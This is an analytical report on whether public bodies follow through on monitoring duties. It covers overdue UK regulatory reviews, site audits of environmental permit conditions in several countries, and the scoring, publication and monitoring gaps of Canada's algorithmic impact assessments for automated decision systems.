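On a more favourable reading, the same lists suggest that reviews are often late but less often skipped altogether. The 47 overdue reviews made up 12% of the about 380 entries on the November 2025 list. Many of the other entries are rules from 2015 or 2016 whose next review is not yet due, which suggests that departments have already reviewed most of them at least once.

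### Which departments kept their promises

The Regulatory Policy Committee published its first league table in April 2025, after the government asked it to release data on each department. Gibson also wrote to the top officials of the eight departments with four or more overdue reviews and asked them to commit to clearing the backlog. The committee's *RPC publishes league table of departments lagging on regulatory evaluation* (2025) includes their answers. The later counts come from the committee's *Post-implementation reviews* (2025) and *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026), and from Gibson's November update.

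| Department | Promised date | April 2025 | December 2025 | May 2026 | November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transport | June 2025, then March 2027 | 36 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Environment (Defra) | "At the earliest opportunity" | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Business and Trade | July 2025, then April 2026 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Energy | Autumn 2025, then April 2026 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Health | "As soon as possible" | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
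| Housing | None, then November 2026 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Science and Technology | April 2026 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Treasury | "In due course" | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The April figure for Health includes a later correction. In summer 2026 the government merged Business and Trade into a new department and split Science and Technology between two departments, so the November figures for those rows count the reviews inherited from the old departments.

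None of these departments cleared its backlog by a date it had set itself. Energy missed two dates, then cleared its backlog after the committee challenged it in May to do so by the next update. Defra did best, although it missed its earlier promise to deal with a backlog of 56 by the end of 2024 and never gave the committee a new date. Vague promises did not predict the result, since the Treasury was just as vague as Defra and still has two reviews overdue.

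The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was responsible for AI policy, had five overdue reviews in April 2025 and promised to finish them by April 2026. By May it had published one, another had dropped off the list because new legislation replaced the rule it covered, and a further review had become overdue. The department expected to publish two of the four overdue reviews in September.

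The government then split the department. In November, two of its overdue reviews were with the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and three were with the enlarged culture department, which had no overdue reviews of its own before the merger. The May and November lists suggest that all four reviews from May were still unfinished and that a fifth was now overdue. The reviews concern copyright, telecoms and probably electronic identification, so they are not direct evidence of how well the department would monitor AI. But the officials who would have been asking others to monitor AI systems were themselves late in carrying out a similar legal duty.

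### Environmental regulations

In 2023 the Office for Environmental Protection, a watchdog, reported that Defra had missed the deadline or not finished the required review for 49 of 56 regulations. The other seven reviews were not yet due, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Regulator criticises Government departments for failing to hold post-implementation reviews*. The reviews still missing included one of the 2018 ban on microbeads, the tiny plastic particles in some cosmetics, according to edie's *Watchdog slams Defra for ‘consistently failing’ to report*.

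Another claim is that 82% of environmental regulations had no published review, but it is unclear which regulations this figure covers. If it covers the same 56, about 46 had no review, and excluding the seven that were not yet due would lower the share only slightly, to 39 of 49 (80%). If it covers all environmental regulations, it includes some that had no legal review requirement, so it can't be used as a completion rate.

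Either way, the figure is out of date. The committee's November 2025 list marks the microbeads rules as "not due yet", so Defra has presumably reviewed them since the figure was compiled. By November 2026 the department had no overdue reviews.

### What naming late departments achieved

The number of overdue reviews fell by 38 between April and December 2025, and Transport and Defra accounted for almost all of the fall. Defra was already improving before the league table. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Defra improves performance on Post Implementation Reviews, but other departments lag behind* (2025) had reported this two months earlier. Transport is therefore the best evidence that public naming works. The committee's *Update on progress against Departments' evaluation commitments* (2025) reports that Transport completed 26 of its 36 overdue reviews by July.

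It would be hard to research and write 26 reviews from scratch in three months, so many were probably drafts waiting for sign-off. That would also explain why Transport's progress then slowed so sharply. If so, the pressure mostly got senior officials and ministers to clear work their staff had already done. The Regulatory Policy Committee had released some data on reviews the previous summer, in *Lack of government action could be leaving ineffective or out of date* (2024), and the backlog was still 85 the following April. The personal letters to top officials may have mattered more than the publication, but their effects can't be separated.

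The pressure did much less to stop new reviews from becoming late. Between November 2025 and April 2026, departments cleared 14 old reviews from the list, or had them removed, and 14 new ones became overdue. Departments get a reminder 12 months ahead, so forgetting the date is a weak excuse. Transport had four reviews coming due in April 2026, and by November it had four newly overdue ones, all written but unpublished. Defra had five coming due and none late. The two departments seem to run their routine work differently, and a league table of old failures may not affect that. Australia finishes nearly all of its equivalent reviews, so the task is feasible.

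The naming had no visible effect on some departments. Housing has had six overdue reviews in every update. The Food Standards Agency's count rose from three to six between November 2025 and April 2026 and has not changed since. In November, Gibson was still waiting for a letter that the agency's chief executive had promised for the autumn.

The Regulatory Policy Committee wrote in 2021 that even properly completed reviews "very rarely" led to changes in the rules. Some of those rules may have been working well, but in *From review to reform* (2026) the committee complained that reviews too often find a regulation is not working as well as it should and nothing changes.

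## Environmental monitoring: what permit files and site visits show

Environmental permits are useful for checking whether developers keep their promises, because many of those promises are physical. If a developer agrees to plant a hedge or put up bat boxes in return for permission to build, anyone with the plans can later visit the site and check for them. Inspectors in South Africa and researchers in England have done this, and both found that developers had kept only about half of their promises. People who review only the files learn less and often get a more favourable picture of compliance.

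### From assessment to permission

An environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a study of the harm a proposed project might do to its surroundings and of ways to limit that harm. Suppose a company wants to build a road past a wetland. Its consultants survey the wildlife, predict how the road will affect it and propose measures such as replacement ponds. The authority that decides the application reads their report and takes comments from official bodies and the public. If it approves the road, it usually attaches conditions, which might ban work in the breeding season, require the ponds and require yearly tests of the water. The tests are a monitoring commitment. The company has also promised to build the ponds, and somebody has to check to find out whether it did.

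The work that should come next is called environmental follow-up. Pinto, Morrison-Saunders and colleagues, in *Distilling and applying criteria for best practice EIA follow-up*, use a standard definition with four parts:

- monitoring, which means collecting data before and after the project starts, both on compliance and on effects
- evaluation, which means comparing the results with standards, predictions or expectations
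- management, which means deciding what to do about any problems and doing it
- communication, which means telling the people affected what the results were

For the road, this would mean testing the water before and after construction, comparing the results with the forecast, repairing a drain that leaks oil, and informing the people who live nearby.

Often little environmental monitoring happens after approval. Langat and Sumba (2018), in *Effectiveness of post-decision stage of the environmental impact assessment process in Kenya*, write that people tend to see the permit decision as the end of the process. Developers must finish the assessment before they can build, but they have much less reason to do anything afterwards. In South Africa's Eastern Cape province, Youthed (2009), in *Assessing and managing the potential for compliance default of applications submitted*, found that developers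 often failed to submit documents due after approval, including emergency plans for sewage works and operating plans for landfill sites.

Regulators also have more reason to deal with the next application than to return to an old one, just as Britain's environment department was late in reviewing most of its own regulations. The Australian National Audit Office's *Managing Compliance with Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act 1999 Conditions* found that the federal environment department had about 24 staff monitoring 635 approved projects with around 8,000 conditions, or more than 300 conditions per person.

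### What the documents show

Dutch law is unusually strict about follow-up. Whenever an authority approves a project after an EIA, it must also set out how and when it will evaluate the effects. The authority does the evaluation itself, and the developer must cooperate. Yet Arts found in *Environmental impact assessment follow up* (1998) that Dutch authorities rarely carried out these evaluations. Arts reviewed practice in the Netherlands and abroad and studied cases including two waste disposal projects, a new urban district near Amsterdam and several roads. Case studies like these can show how to do an evaluation and what gets in the way, but they can't establish how often authorities do one.

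One likely reason for the neglect is that the body that approved a project is also responsible for monitoring it, and gains little from discovering that the project is harmful. In 2024, consultants working for the Dutch infrastructure ministry still thought the country was not making full use of follow-up.

Developers in Finland must propose a follow-up programme in their EIA report, though the rules do not say what the programme should contain. Researchers traced these proposals at the national road agency, which they expected to be a good example because a highways law also requires it to monitor the effects of its roads. The agency managed 50 projects that needed an EIA between 1994 and 2007. Of the 46 that reached the report stage, 43 (93%) had a follow-up proposal. By 2008, 13 of the roads were at least partly open to traffic, and follow-up had begun on seven of them.

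Follow-up was under way on 54% of the 13 open roads, which is a fairer measure than the share of all 43 proposals. Even 54% may be slightly unfair to the agency, because some of the 13 were only partly open.

The researchers then read the documents for those seven roads and for an earlier pilot project. In six of the eight cases, the authority overseeing the EIA had made no comment on the follow-up proposal. The road agency and its partners nevertheless did most of what their final programmes set out. They monitored nature in every case, typically by counting birds or game and by sampling water, but in more than half they paid little attention to social and economic effects. Six programmes ended with a final report. In two of them, someone had proposed further work, but there was no money for it.

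The predictions in the EIA reports were mostly correct, but they were usually limited to whether an effect would be good or bad, which can be easy to predict. For example, it is fairly safe to forecast that a new motorway will spoil the view. Most of the wrong predictions were of harm that the follow-up did not find. The agency's own follow-up reports rarely compared results with predictions, so the researchers had to do it themselves.

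Accurate predictions of harm do not ensure that anyone acts on them, as the case of Kiserian Dam, near Nairobi, shows. The dam's 2005 EIA listed seven likely harms. Langat and Sumba reviewed documents and interviewed the bodies responsible for dealing with the harms under the management plan, such as the water board and local officials. They found that all the harms had occurred except an increase in waterborne disease. The planned measures were in place for only two of the six, reduced flow downstream and erosion along the shore. Nobody had carried out the measures against silt, waterweed, nutrients or oxygen-poor water.

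The assessors had also left out several of the dam's worst problems. Sewage and slaughterhouse waste ran into the reservoir, the rivers feeding it were drying up, and people broke through the fence to fish and pump water. By August 2017 the water level had fallen so far that the dam stopped supplying water. The operator collected data on rainfall, volume, spillage and water quality to run the dam, not to check the EIA. This is a single dam. The evidence on what was done comes largely from the bodies that were supposed to do it, so the true record could be worse.

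### Whether projects that report are typical

The Finnish researchers could compare predictions with results only for roads that had follow-up reports, so their work can't show whether the predictions also held for the six open roads without them. The projects that report could be better than the rest, because a well-run project is more likely to have the staff and the data. This seems to have been true at the World Bank, where projects with rates of return calculated both before and after the project had better outcomes than the others. The projects that report could also be worse, if regulators demand reports mainly from the projects that worry them.

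Youthed's study provides weak evidence that the first effect is stronger. The average compliance rate in her study was 51%, compared with 63% in a 1992 study of artificial waterways in Western Australia. She suggests that earlier researchers mostly looked at high-profile projects under close supervision. The evidence is weak because the two studies come from different countries and may have counted compliance differently. Reports that developers write or pay for may also flatter them, as an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat found.

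### Inspections in the Eastern Cape

Youthed worked for the provincial regulator, and she and her colleagues visited the projects. They started with 146 projects, nearly all those the regulator's Queenstown office had approved in the five years to 2004. They could not assess 29 of these because work had not started or they could not reach the site safely, which left 117. Most visits were unannounced, and the inspectors usually worked in teams of two or three. They checked each project against its permit conditions and rated its overall effect on the environment from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

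On average, developers had broken 49% of their conditions, but few projects were close to average. Inspectors found no breaches at 24 projects, while 18 had broken at least 90% of their conditions. Every project that had broken all its conditions belonged to a government body, and most of these were low-income housing schemes and roads. Private companies ran more than half of the projects with no breaches. Youthed suspects that companies worry about bad publicity and their next application, whereas the law makes it very hard for one part of the South African government to prosecute another. The same difficulty could arise with government AI systems, where the promoter and the overseer often both belong to the state.

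On average, inspectors also could not check 37% of a project's conditions. Youthed puts compliance at 51%, so the 49% must be a share of the conditions they could check. Inspectors therefore confirmed that developers had kept very roughly a third of all their conditions (51% of the remaining 63%).

The visits may have improved compliance. They began in late 2003, and the average share of broken conditions fell from 56% for projects that applied in 2003 to 34% for those that applied in 2004. Youthed thinks word got around that the regulator was checking, but accepts that the timing could be a coincidence.

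### Wildlife features on English housing estates

Chapman, Tait and Postlethwaite (2024) checked 42 new housing estates in England, with 5,935 homes in total, for *Lost Nature*. The researchers, from the University of Sheffield, were working for the campaign group Wild Justice. The estates had gone through the ordinary planning system, in which a local council grants permission on the legally binding condition that the developer provides certain features for wildlife.

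The researchers chose five councils in different parts of the country, all of which had put the necessary documents online. In each, they picked six to ten estates with at least ten homes, at least one completed phase and some wildlife features to look for. The oldest permission dated from 2012.

The researchers first read the plans and listed everything the developer had promised. Then, in the summer of 2024, they walked every street and public area, examined every tree in public space and looked for bird and bat boxes on every house. Two people visited 38 of the 42 estates, to reduce the chance of missing something. A living tree scored 1, a sickly one 0.5 and a dead one 0. An area of wildflower grassland scored only if it contained roughly the right plants. The researchers left out private gardens, where a homeowner might have removed a hedge, and any feature they could not get close enough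 to see.

| Feature | Promised | Found | Share found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trees | 4,654 | 2,820 | 61% |
| Sections of hedge | 126 | 66 | 52% |
| Areas of wildflower grassland | 194 | 79 | 41% |
| Bird boxes | 447 | 114 | 26% |
| Bat boxes | 421 | 107 | 25% |
| Hedgehog highways (gaps in fences, counted by estate) | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| Insect boxes | 12 | 0 | 0% |

Chapman and colleagues found 53% of the promised features overall, or 34% without the trees. The 53% mostly reflects trees, which make up about three-quarters of all the items. Bird and bat boxes make up more than half of the rest and lower the 34%. Without trees or boxes, the share found is about 44% for the remaining features, such as hedges, ponds and grassland. In all these figures, one bat box counts as much as a whole meadow. The researchers accepted this because they wanted to measure whether developers did what they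 had promised, not how much the features helped wildlife.

The problem seems to be widespread rather than limited to a few bad companies. The average share found was between 51% and 56% for every type of developer, from small local firms to national housebuilders, and between 44% and 64% for the five councils. Individual estates ranged from 0% to 95%, and estates by the same builder could differ a lot. The 0% estate was a small one where the developer should have put up three bat boxes to replace a roost lost when a building came down.

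Some of the failures look like poor coordination. Bat boxes built into walls often appear on different drawings from the ones bricklayers use. Contractors mowed some meadows every fortnight as if they were lawns. On one estate they were planting a tree in August, in 30°C heat, because it had arrived weeks early. Councils could have caught many of these problems, but their enforcement teams mostly respond to public complaints, and few of their officers are trained to recognise a seed mix.

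A campaign group paid for the work, and the researchers did not name the estates, so nobody else can repeat the count. They also could not always tell whether the developer had failed to sow a meadow or a contractor had later ruined it. On the other hand, the figure for trees may be too generous. At one estate they visited twice, many of the trees that looked healthy in April were dead by August.

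### Conditions too vague to check

Some conditions are also worded so loosely that nobody can tell whether the developer has broken them. In a later audit, from 2019–20, ANAO examined 43 Australian approvals and found that 34 (79%) had at least one condition that went against the department's drafting guidelines or contained a clerical error. Some of these flaws would make no difference, so 79% overstates the share of approvals that would be hard to enforce. But the auditors also described a case in which the wording mattered a great deal.

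In 2017 the department approved a tourism and housing development in Cairns, near a roost of spectacled flying-foxes, a threatened species of large bat. One condition prohibited any "significant increase" in the number of young that the bats aborted or abandoned, defined as an increase that was "important, notable, or of consequence". Wildlife carers then reported finding 426 abandoned young and 334 dead flying-foxes. Australia's national science agency advised that deaths were well above the level of previous years and that nothing similar had been reported at other roosts. Officials struggled to decide whether this was a significant increase. After a site visit, they found no evidence tying the deaths directly to the building work.

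A numerical threshold in the condition, such as twice the average of the previous five years, would have settled whether the increase was significant. The department would still have needed good records from this roost and others to determine what caused the deaths. The retraining triggers for Britain's benefit-advances model have the same gap.

Youthed's inspectors could not check 37% of conditions, and vague wording was only one reason. Some conditions applied to a later stage of the project. Others, such as a duty to run an environmental education programme, left nothing to see on site. As an example of vague wording, Youthed describes a road that must have "adequate" protection against erosion. The regulator may expect stone-lined drains and replanted slopes, while the builder might think a couple of earth ditches are enough. Erosion was one of the most common subjects of a breach.

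### Effects that nobody measures

A developer can also meet every condition without anyone finding out whether the conditions helped. Some bird boxes on the English estates faced south with no shade, where chicks can die from the heat. One estate's boxes were upside down. Some builders had installed only one swift brick (a hollow brick that swifts nest in), although swifts prefer to nest in colonies. Somebody would have to count birds to find out whether the boxes worked, but the conditions generally required developers only to install the boxes.

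In its 2013–14 audit, Australia's ANAO examined 64 approvals, 10% of the total, and found little evidence that the department had actively monitored 44 of them (69%). In 10 of the 64, the developer was late with at least one required plan, and the department did not know that eight of these plans were late. For 41 of 67 approved plans, the files had only partial or limited evidence that anyone had assessed them properly.

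These findings are about records, and an official may have phoned a developer without making a note of it. But the auditors also concluded that the department knew little about how far many of the projects had got, including whether they had reached risky stages such as clearing the ground. The department is therefore unlikely to have been measuring the effects of that work.

### Whether every condition deserves a check

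Regulators can fairly reply that many conditions are not worth the cost of a visit. Officials often include standard conditions as a precaution, such as a ban on digging new gravel pits for a project that needs no gravel. Youthed's results partly support this defence. In 39% of the projects, developers had broken at least half of their conditions, but the inspectors rated the environmental impact below medium. Many of the breaches concerned litter, missing documents or trees meant to screen a site from view.

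Standard conditions can also be the easiest to check. ANAO found that the Australian department had a sounder basis for monitoring where it used common reporting requirements than where officials wrote one-off conditions for each project. There is therefore a stronger case for ignoring standard precautions that do not apply to the project than for ignoring standard routine duties, such as telling the regulator when work starts.

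The inspectors also had to visit the sites to learn which breaches were harmless. Another 15% of the projects had many breaches and at least a medium impact, including a road where serious erosion followed and a bridge collapsed. Projects with more breaches tended to have a higher impact, but the correlation was only moderate (a rank correlation of 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match). Some large road upgrades met most of their conditions but still had a high impact because of their size. The inspectors judged impact mainly by eye, so they could have missed slow or hidden damage.

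All of this supports visiting selected sites more than it supports visiting none. Youthed built a simple scoring tool to predict which new projects would need follow-up, and its predictions matched the inspectors' findings in three of four tests. Choosing well takes some preparation, such as assessing each project's risk. The Australian department had required a risk assessment for every approved project since 2011, but ANAO found that 40% of the projects it examined had none.

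### Kept on paper, broken on site

Desk audits tend to find fewer breaches than site visits. In 2023 and 2024 the Australian government checked whether developers had provided their "offsets", areas of land they protect to make up for habitat destroyed elsewhere. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that developers had breached their offset conditions, or might have, in one in seven of 222 approvals. In a further 120 projects with a high environmental impact, a quarter of developers had not secured the land they needed, or might not have. Officials did most of this work from their desks, and they chose projects they thought were risky, which should have raised the figures.

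The English researchers found nearly half of the promised features missing from estates they had not selected for risk. The two results come from different countries and concern different promises, so the method of checking cannot explain the whole gap. But a desk audit cannot easily establish that the right trees are growing on a piece of land, even when it can confirm that the developer has secured the land and filed a plan for it.

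Documents also contain little about how organisations arrange their follow-up. Pinto and colleagues tested 24 criteria for good follow-up on a marina in New South Wales, using only public documents. They found the method useful, but thought some criteria, especially those on governance, would need other evidence such as interviews.

The meadows on the English estates are a clear example of a problem that doesn't show up in the files. Wildflowers do best in poor soil, so every meadow's management plan required contractors to remove the cut grass instead of leaving it to rot. Chapman and colleagues found little sign that anyone was doing this on any of the estates. A council officer checking the files would have found a suitable plan for each meadow and could reasonably have marked the condition as met.

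## Canada's algorithmic impact assessments: what the published record shows

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) before they launch a system that makes decisions about people or helps officials make them. Departments must also publish the result, monitor the system's outcomes on a schedule, and update the AIA regularly. Like environmental permit files, Canadian AIAs are written before approval and contain promises about what will happen afterwards. Outsiders can read many of these promises but can learn very little about whether departments kept them.

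### Which systems the directive covers

The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that sets management rules for the federal government, introduced the directive in 2019. It applies to about 97 institutions, according to the *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, published by the board's staff at the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. The directive covers any system that makes, or helps an official make, a decision affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a visa or a benefit. The system doesn't have to use AI, so a set of scoring rules is covered if it replaces or assists an official's judgement. Pilots are also covered if their results affect real applicants. Software that only applies a clear legal test, such as a minimum age of 18, is not covered.

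The directive does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency because of the law that created the agency. It also does not apply to national security systems, although the Secretariat encourages the departments that run them to comply as far as they safely can. Departments that are covered can ask an internal government board for an exception to a particular requirement.

Systems that a department developed or bought before 1 April 2020 are exempt from the directive unless the department has significantly modified them. Significant modifications include upgrading a system's analytical abilities and using it for a new group of clients or a different service. Routine maintenance, security patches and retraining that leaves a model working much as before don't count. An old system can therefore stay exempt for years, even if the applications it handles become quite different from those of 2019.

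One possible example is Chinook, which Canada's immigration department has used since 2018 to condense visa files so that officers can decide them faster. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department maintains Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel and is not AI. Even if so, the directive could still apply, because the scope guide lists summaries of client information for officers among the activities covered. But the department had Chinook before the cut-off, so it would need an AIA only if it had significantly modified the tool since.

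### What departments must monitor, and who checks

The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets out the two duties that matter most here. Under subsection 6.3.2, the senior official responsible must develop "processes to monitor the outcomes" of the system on a schedule, to catch unintended effects and to verify that the system complies with the law. Under subsection 6.1.3, the official must review and update the AIA on a schedule, and also when the system's functions or scope change. The government has amended the directive since 2023, but the Secretariat's May 2026 guidance, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, still refers to both duties under the same numbers. It adds that departments must approve the updated assessments.

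A department that wrote a monitoring procedure and never used it would satisfy the literal wording of subsection 6.3.2. The Secretariat plainly expects more, because its guidance lists "testing and monitoring outcomes" among the basic requirements. But neither duty comes with a fixed interval or a list of things to measure. A department could choose to review an AIA every year or every five years, though the guidance suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people or carry high risks. Unless the department publishes its choice, nobody outside can tell that a review is late. The same problem affects the "regular" fairness assessments that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions promised.

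The monitoring duty also does not increase with a system's risk. The directive sorts systems into four impact levels, and requirements such as expert review become stricter at the higher ones, but the Secretariat's guidance places monitoring among the requirements that are the same at every level. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed compliance framework for Canadian organisations, instead lists continuous monitoring as a requirement for Level IV, the highest.

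The office of the government's Chief Information Officer, part of the Secretariat, oversees compliance. The 2023 text set no fixed penalty for a breach, and the Treasury Board could respond with any measure that it considered appropriate and the Financial Administration Act allowed. *AI Governance on the Ground*, by the research group World Privacy Forum, draws on an interview with Deshaies, an official on the Secretariat's specialist team, who said that departments don't have to involve the team when they write an AIA. Deshaies thought that AIAs had improved over five years but still varied in quality, and that they tended to be more robust when departments worked with the team.

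### Working through a score

The AIA is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps a department takes to reduce the risk. Each answer has a point value. The table shows the maximum score for each group of risk questions and invented scores for a system that ranks benefit applications by how closely an officer should review them.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Invented example |
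| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project | 10 | 22 | 10 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 7 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 90 |

The example scores 90 out of 169, or 53%, so it starts at Level III (high impact). Level I (little or no impact) covers scores of 0–25%, Level II (moderate) covers 26–50%, Level III covers 51–75% and Level IV (very high) covers 76–100%.

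The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 80% of them, which takes 62 points, can deduct 15% from its risk score. With 62 points, a risk score of 90 falls to 76.5, which is 45% of the maximum, and the system drops from Level III to Level II. With 61 points, there would be no deduction and the system would stay at Level III.

That one point can affect which rules apply. Under the 2023 requirements, a human must make the final decision at Level III and the department's top official must approve the launch, but neither rule applies at Level II. The deduction can lower a system by at most one level, and it doesn't change the level of most systems, only those scoring slightly above a boundary, such as between 51% and 58%.

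The rule for unknown answers may matter more. The Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know the answer. This is strict for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but lenient for risk questions, where the lowest score normally means the least risk. In the example, six points' worth of risks that nobody had looked into would cut the score to 84, or just under 50%, putting the system at Level II without any deduction for safeguards.

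### Whether a promise earns the same credit as proof

Departments complete the algorithmic impact assessment at the beginning of the design phase, when few safeguards can exist yet, and again shortly before launch, to check that the answers describe the system they built. They publish the second version.

In autumn 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed new questions that departments could answer with plans as well as finished work. One asked "Will you undertake / Have you undertaken bias mitigations" while developing and testing the model. Another asked whether the department had assessed, or would assess, how the system performs for people of different ages, races and genders. These were drafts, and the final wording may differ. Departments complete the form early in the design phase and again later, so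 offering both tenses makes sense as long as somebody later checks whether the planned work was done.

The second algorithmic impact assessment can confirm that work due before launch was done, such as bias tests on the training data, but it can't confirm monitoring, because the system isn't running yet. Any mitigation points a department gets for work it will do after launch therefore rest on a promise. The department must be ready to produce documents on request, but at that stage the most it can produce is a plan.

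Under the Secretariat's guidance, a project's level changes only when the department completes a new AIA. If the benefits system in the example qualified for Level II partly because of a safeguard that staff abandoned in its second year, its published rating would stay at Level II until the department redid the assessment. The scheduled review is the main protection against such outdated ratings.

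Outside experts review some of the paperwork. Under the 2023 text, systems above Level I need a peer review, and the department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch. In its *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat asks reviewers to examine the AIA and its supporting documents. Like the score, the peer review checks the appraisal, and nobody has to repeat it after a year of use.

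### How many AIAs departments have published

In the early days of the directive, the Globe and Mail found that departments had submitted only one AIA, from the Treasury Board itself, according to Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. The newspaper also reported that the Department of National Defence had failed to do an AIA, which suggests that the count was low at least partly because departments skipped the step.

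Departments had published 22 AIAs by August 2024 (World Privacy Forum, 2024), or about five a year since compliance became compulsory in April 2020. The total has probably grown since then.

A count of AIAs measures how often departments write appraisals. Like the number of British major projects with an evaluation plan, it does not measure whether the follow-up took place. A better measure would be the share of AIAs that departments had reviewed by the date they set themselves, but calculating it would require the review schedules as well as the assessments.

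### Comparing the AIAs with the AI Register

In November 2025 the Canadian government released its first register of the AI systems that federal bodies use or are developing. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 organisations. Many of these systems don't need an AIA. For example, a tool that transcribes meetings makes no decision about anybody. Dividing the 22 AIAs by the 409 systems gives 5%, but that is not a fair measure of how often departments did the assessments they needed to do.

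Das and colleagues also found that 39% of the systems were in production and 21.4% used personal information, which allows narrower comparisons. The last row of the table assumes that systems using personal information were as likely as the others to be in production, which may be wrong.

| Base for the comparison | Systems | 22 AIAs as a share of the base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All systems in the register | 409 | 5% |
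| Systems in production | About 160 | 14% |
| Systems using personal information | About 88 | 25% |
| Systems in production that use personal information | About 34 | 65% |

The last row probably comes closest to the group that needs an AIA, but none of these figures is a completion rate. The AIA count is 15 months older than the register. Some AIAs may cover rule-based software that the register leaves out because it isn't AI. The register includes systems from the Canada Revenue Agency, which is exempt from the directive, and probably some systems from before April 2020. About a quarter of the entries lack information on what data the system uses, so the number using personal information could be much higher than 88.

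Das and colleagues report that 86% of the systems are for internal use, but the directive can apply to these systems too. Some systems that only officials use still affect the public, such as the border agency's tool for scoring the risk of packages. Under the scope guide, the directive applies to a system if officials see its score while making a decision about someone.

The register also can't serve as an independent check for missing AIAs because, according to the OECD, the government compiled this early version from existing sources, including the AIAs themselves, access to information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. A system that a department never disclosed could easily be absent from both lists. About 160 of the Canadian government's more than 200 departments and agencies have no entries in the register. Some may use no AI, but it would be surprising if none of them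 used any.

### What the register entries leave out

Das and colleagues examined what the register reveals about how people run these systems. One researcher coded the text of the entries using a framework that covers the algorithm, the bureaucratic procedures around it and the discretion of the staff who use it. The team then discussed the codes and settled disagreements. They did not measure how often independent coders would have agreed, so their findings depend more on interpretation than the counts do.

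The researchers found that entries focus on the technology and its expected benefits, such as reducing workloads and managing backlogs. Few entries explain how staff learn to use a system or recognise its mistakes. The register has a field for results, but the researchers treat its contents as intended results, so a reader can learn that a department hoped to save time but not whether it did.

The entries also vary in how openly they discuss uncertainty. Entries for some pilots of legal research tools describe an ongoing evaluation in which staff compare the AI's output with their usual work. Entries for established systems are worded more confidently. The entry for a tool that verifies identity documents for social insurance numbers emphasises speed and does not discuss poor images or new kinds of fraud. Other entries mention no limitations. This pattern suggests that departments mostly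 report testing at the pilot stage, though they may continue to test later without updating the entry.

The team conclude that registers like this risk turning accountability into a "performative compliance exercise". They acknowledge that they studied the register's text and not the daily running of the systems, so the phrase describes the register better than it describes the departments' conduct. A short entry was never likely to contain a monitoring plan, but it could include the date of the last check and a link to the AIA. Both would be easy to add, and readers could see at once which systems lacked them.

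One practical obstacle visible in the register is that outside suppliers developed 38% of the systems, with Microsoft alone accounting for 46 of them. To monitor a bought system, a department needs access to it, and the supplier may release new versions without involving the department. The 2023 directive addresses part of this problem by requiring departments that use proprietary software to make sure the government keeps the right to access and test it for an audit or investigation. Routine monthly monitoring would need broader contract terms.

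### The visa triage system

The most detailed public evidence on a single system concerns a model that the immigration department uses to sort visitor visa applications from outside Canada by complexity. The model can also approve an applicant's eligibility in straightforward cases, but it cannot refuse anyone. An officer screens each automatically approved applicant for admissibility, and officers make the final decision on every application.

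Das, Ahmed and colleagues examined the AIA for this system and a peer review by the National Research Council, a federal research agency. The AIA rated the system at Level II. According to the assessment, the department has documented processes for bias testing and for fixing problems with data quality, as well as audit trails, a log of changes and records of when officers override the system. These are roughly the materials someone would need to monitor the system properly, but many of them are not public, according to repeated notes in the assessment.

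For the visa system, the department has taken the earlier steps of a monitoring commitment by writing the promise down, choosing methods and setting up records. Outsiders cannot see the next steps. The AIA contains little detail on how the sorting affects what happens to applications, and the form has little room for it because only nine of the 65 risk questions require a written explanation.

The peer reviewers endorsed a plan to retrain the models every three months and recommended monitoring the settings used each time. Retraining keeps a model in step with changes in the applications, but the version in use may then differ from the one the reviewers examined. Under the scope guide, retraining that doesn't significantly affect how a system works does not require a new AIA. The department could therefore introduce four slightly different models a year under the same assessment, and only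 a scheduled review would routinely require it to consider their combined effect. Das and colleagues write that Level II systems must have quarterly reviews, but the Secretariat's guidance leaves the frequency to departments.

There is one sign that the department has kept the AIA current. The researchers describe an assessment with 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions, but in the autumn of 2024 the questionnaire had only 51 and 34, according to slides by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. The department must therefore have completed or redone this AIA after the form changed. If the system was already running by then, this would be an example of an update.

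When the model approves an application, no officer makes a separate decision on eligibility unless something in the file prompts one. To monitor outcomes, the department would need to give officers a random sample of these files to decide from scratch, because mistaken approvals would otherwise tend to go unnoticed. It would also need to use the audit trail to compare waiting times and refusal rates between the tiers, and between applicants from different countries who had similar files.

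Many of the applicants' complaints were about waiting. The researchers collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration and used software to sort them into 42 topics. Three of these topics, covering about 5% of the posts, were specifically about visitor visas. People tried to work out why officers had refused them and how much money they should show in their bank account. One wrote that the official processing time had grown from around 210 days to more than 390. Another wanted her parents with her when she gave birth and worried about a second refusal.

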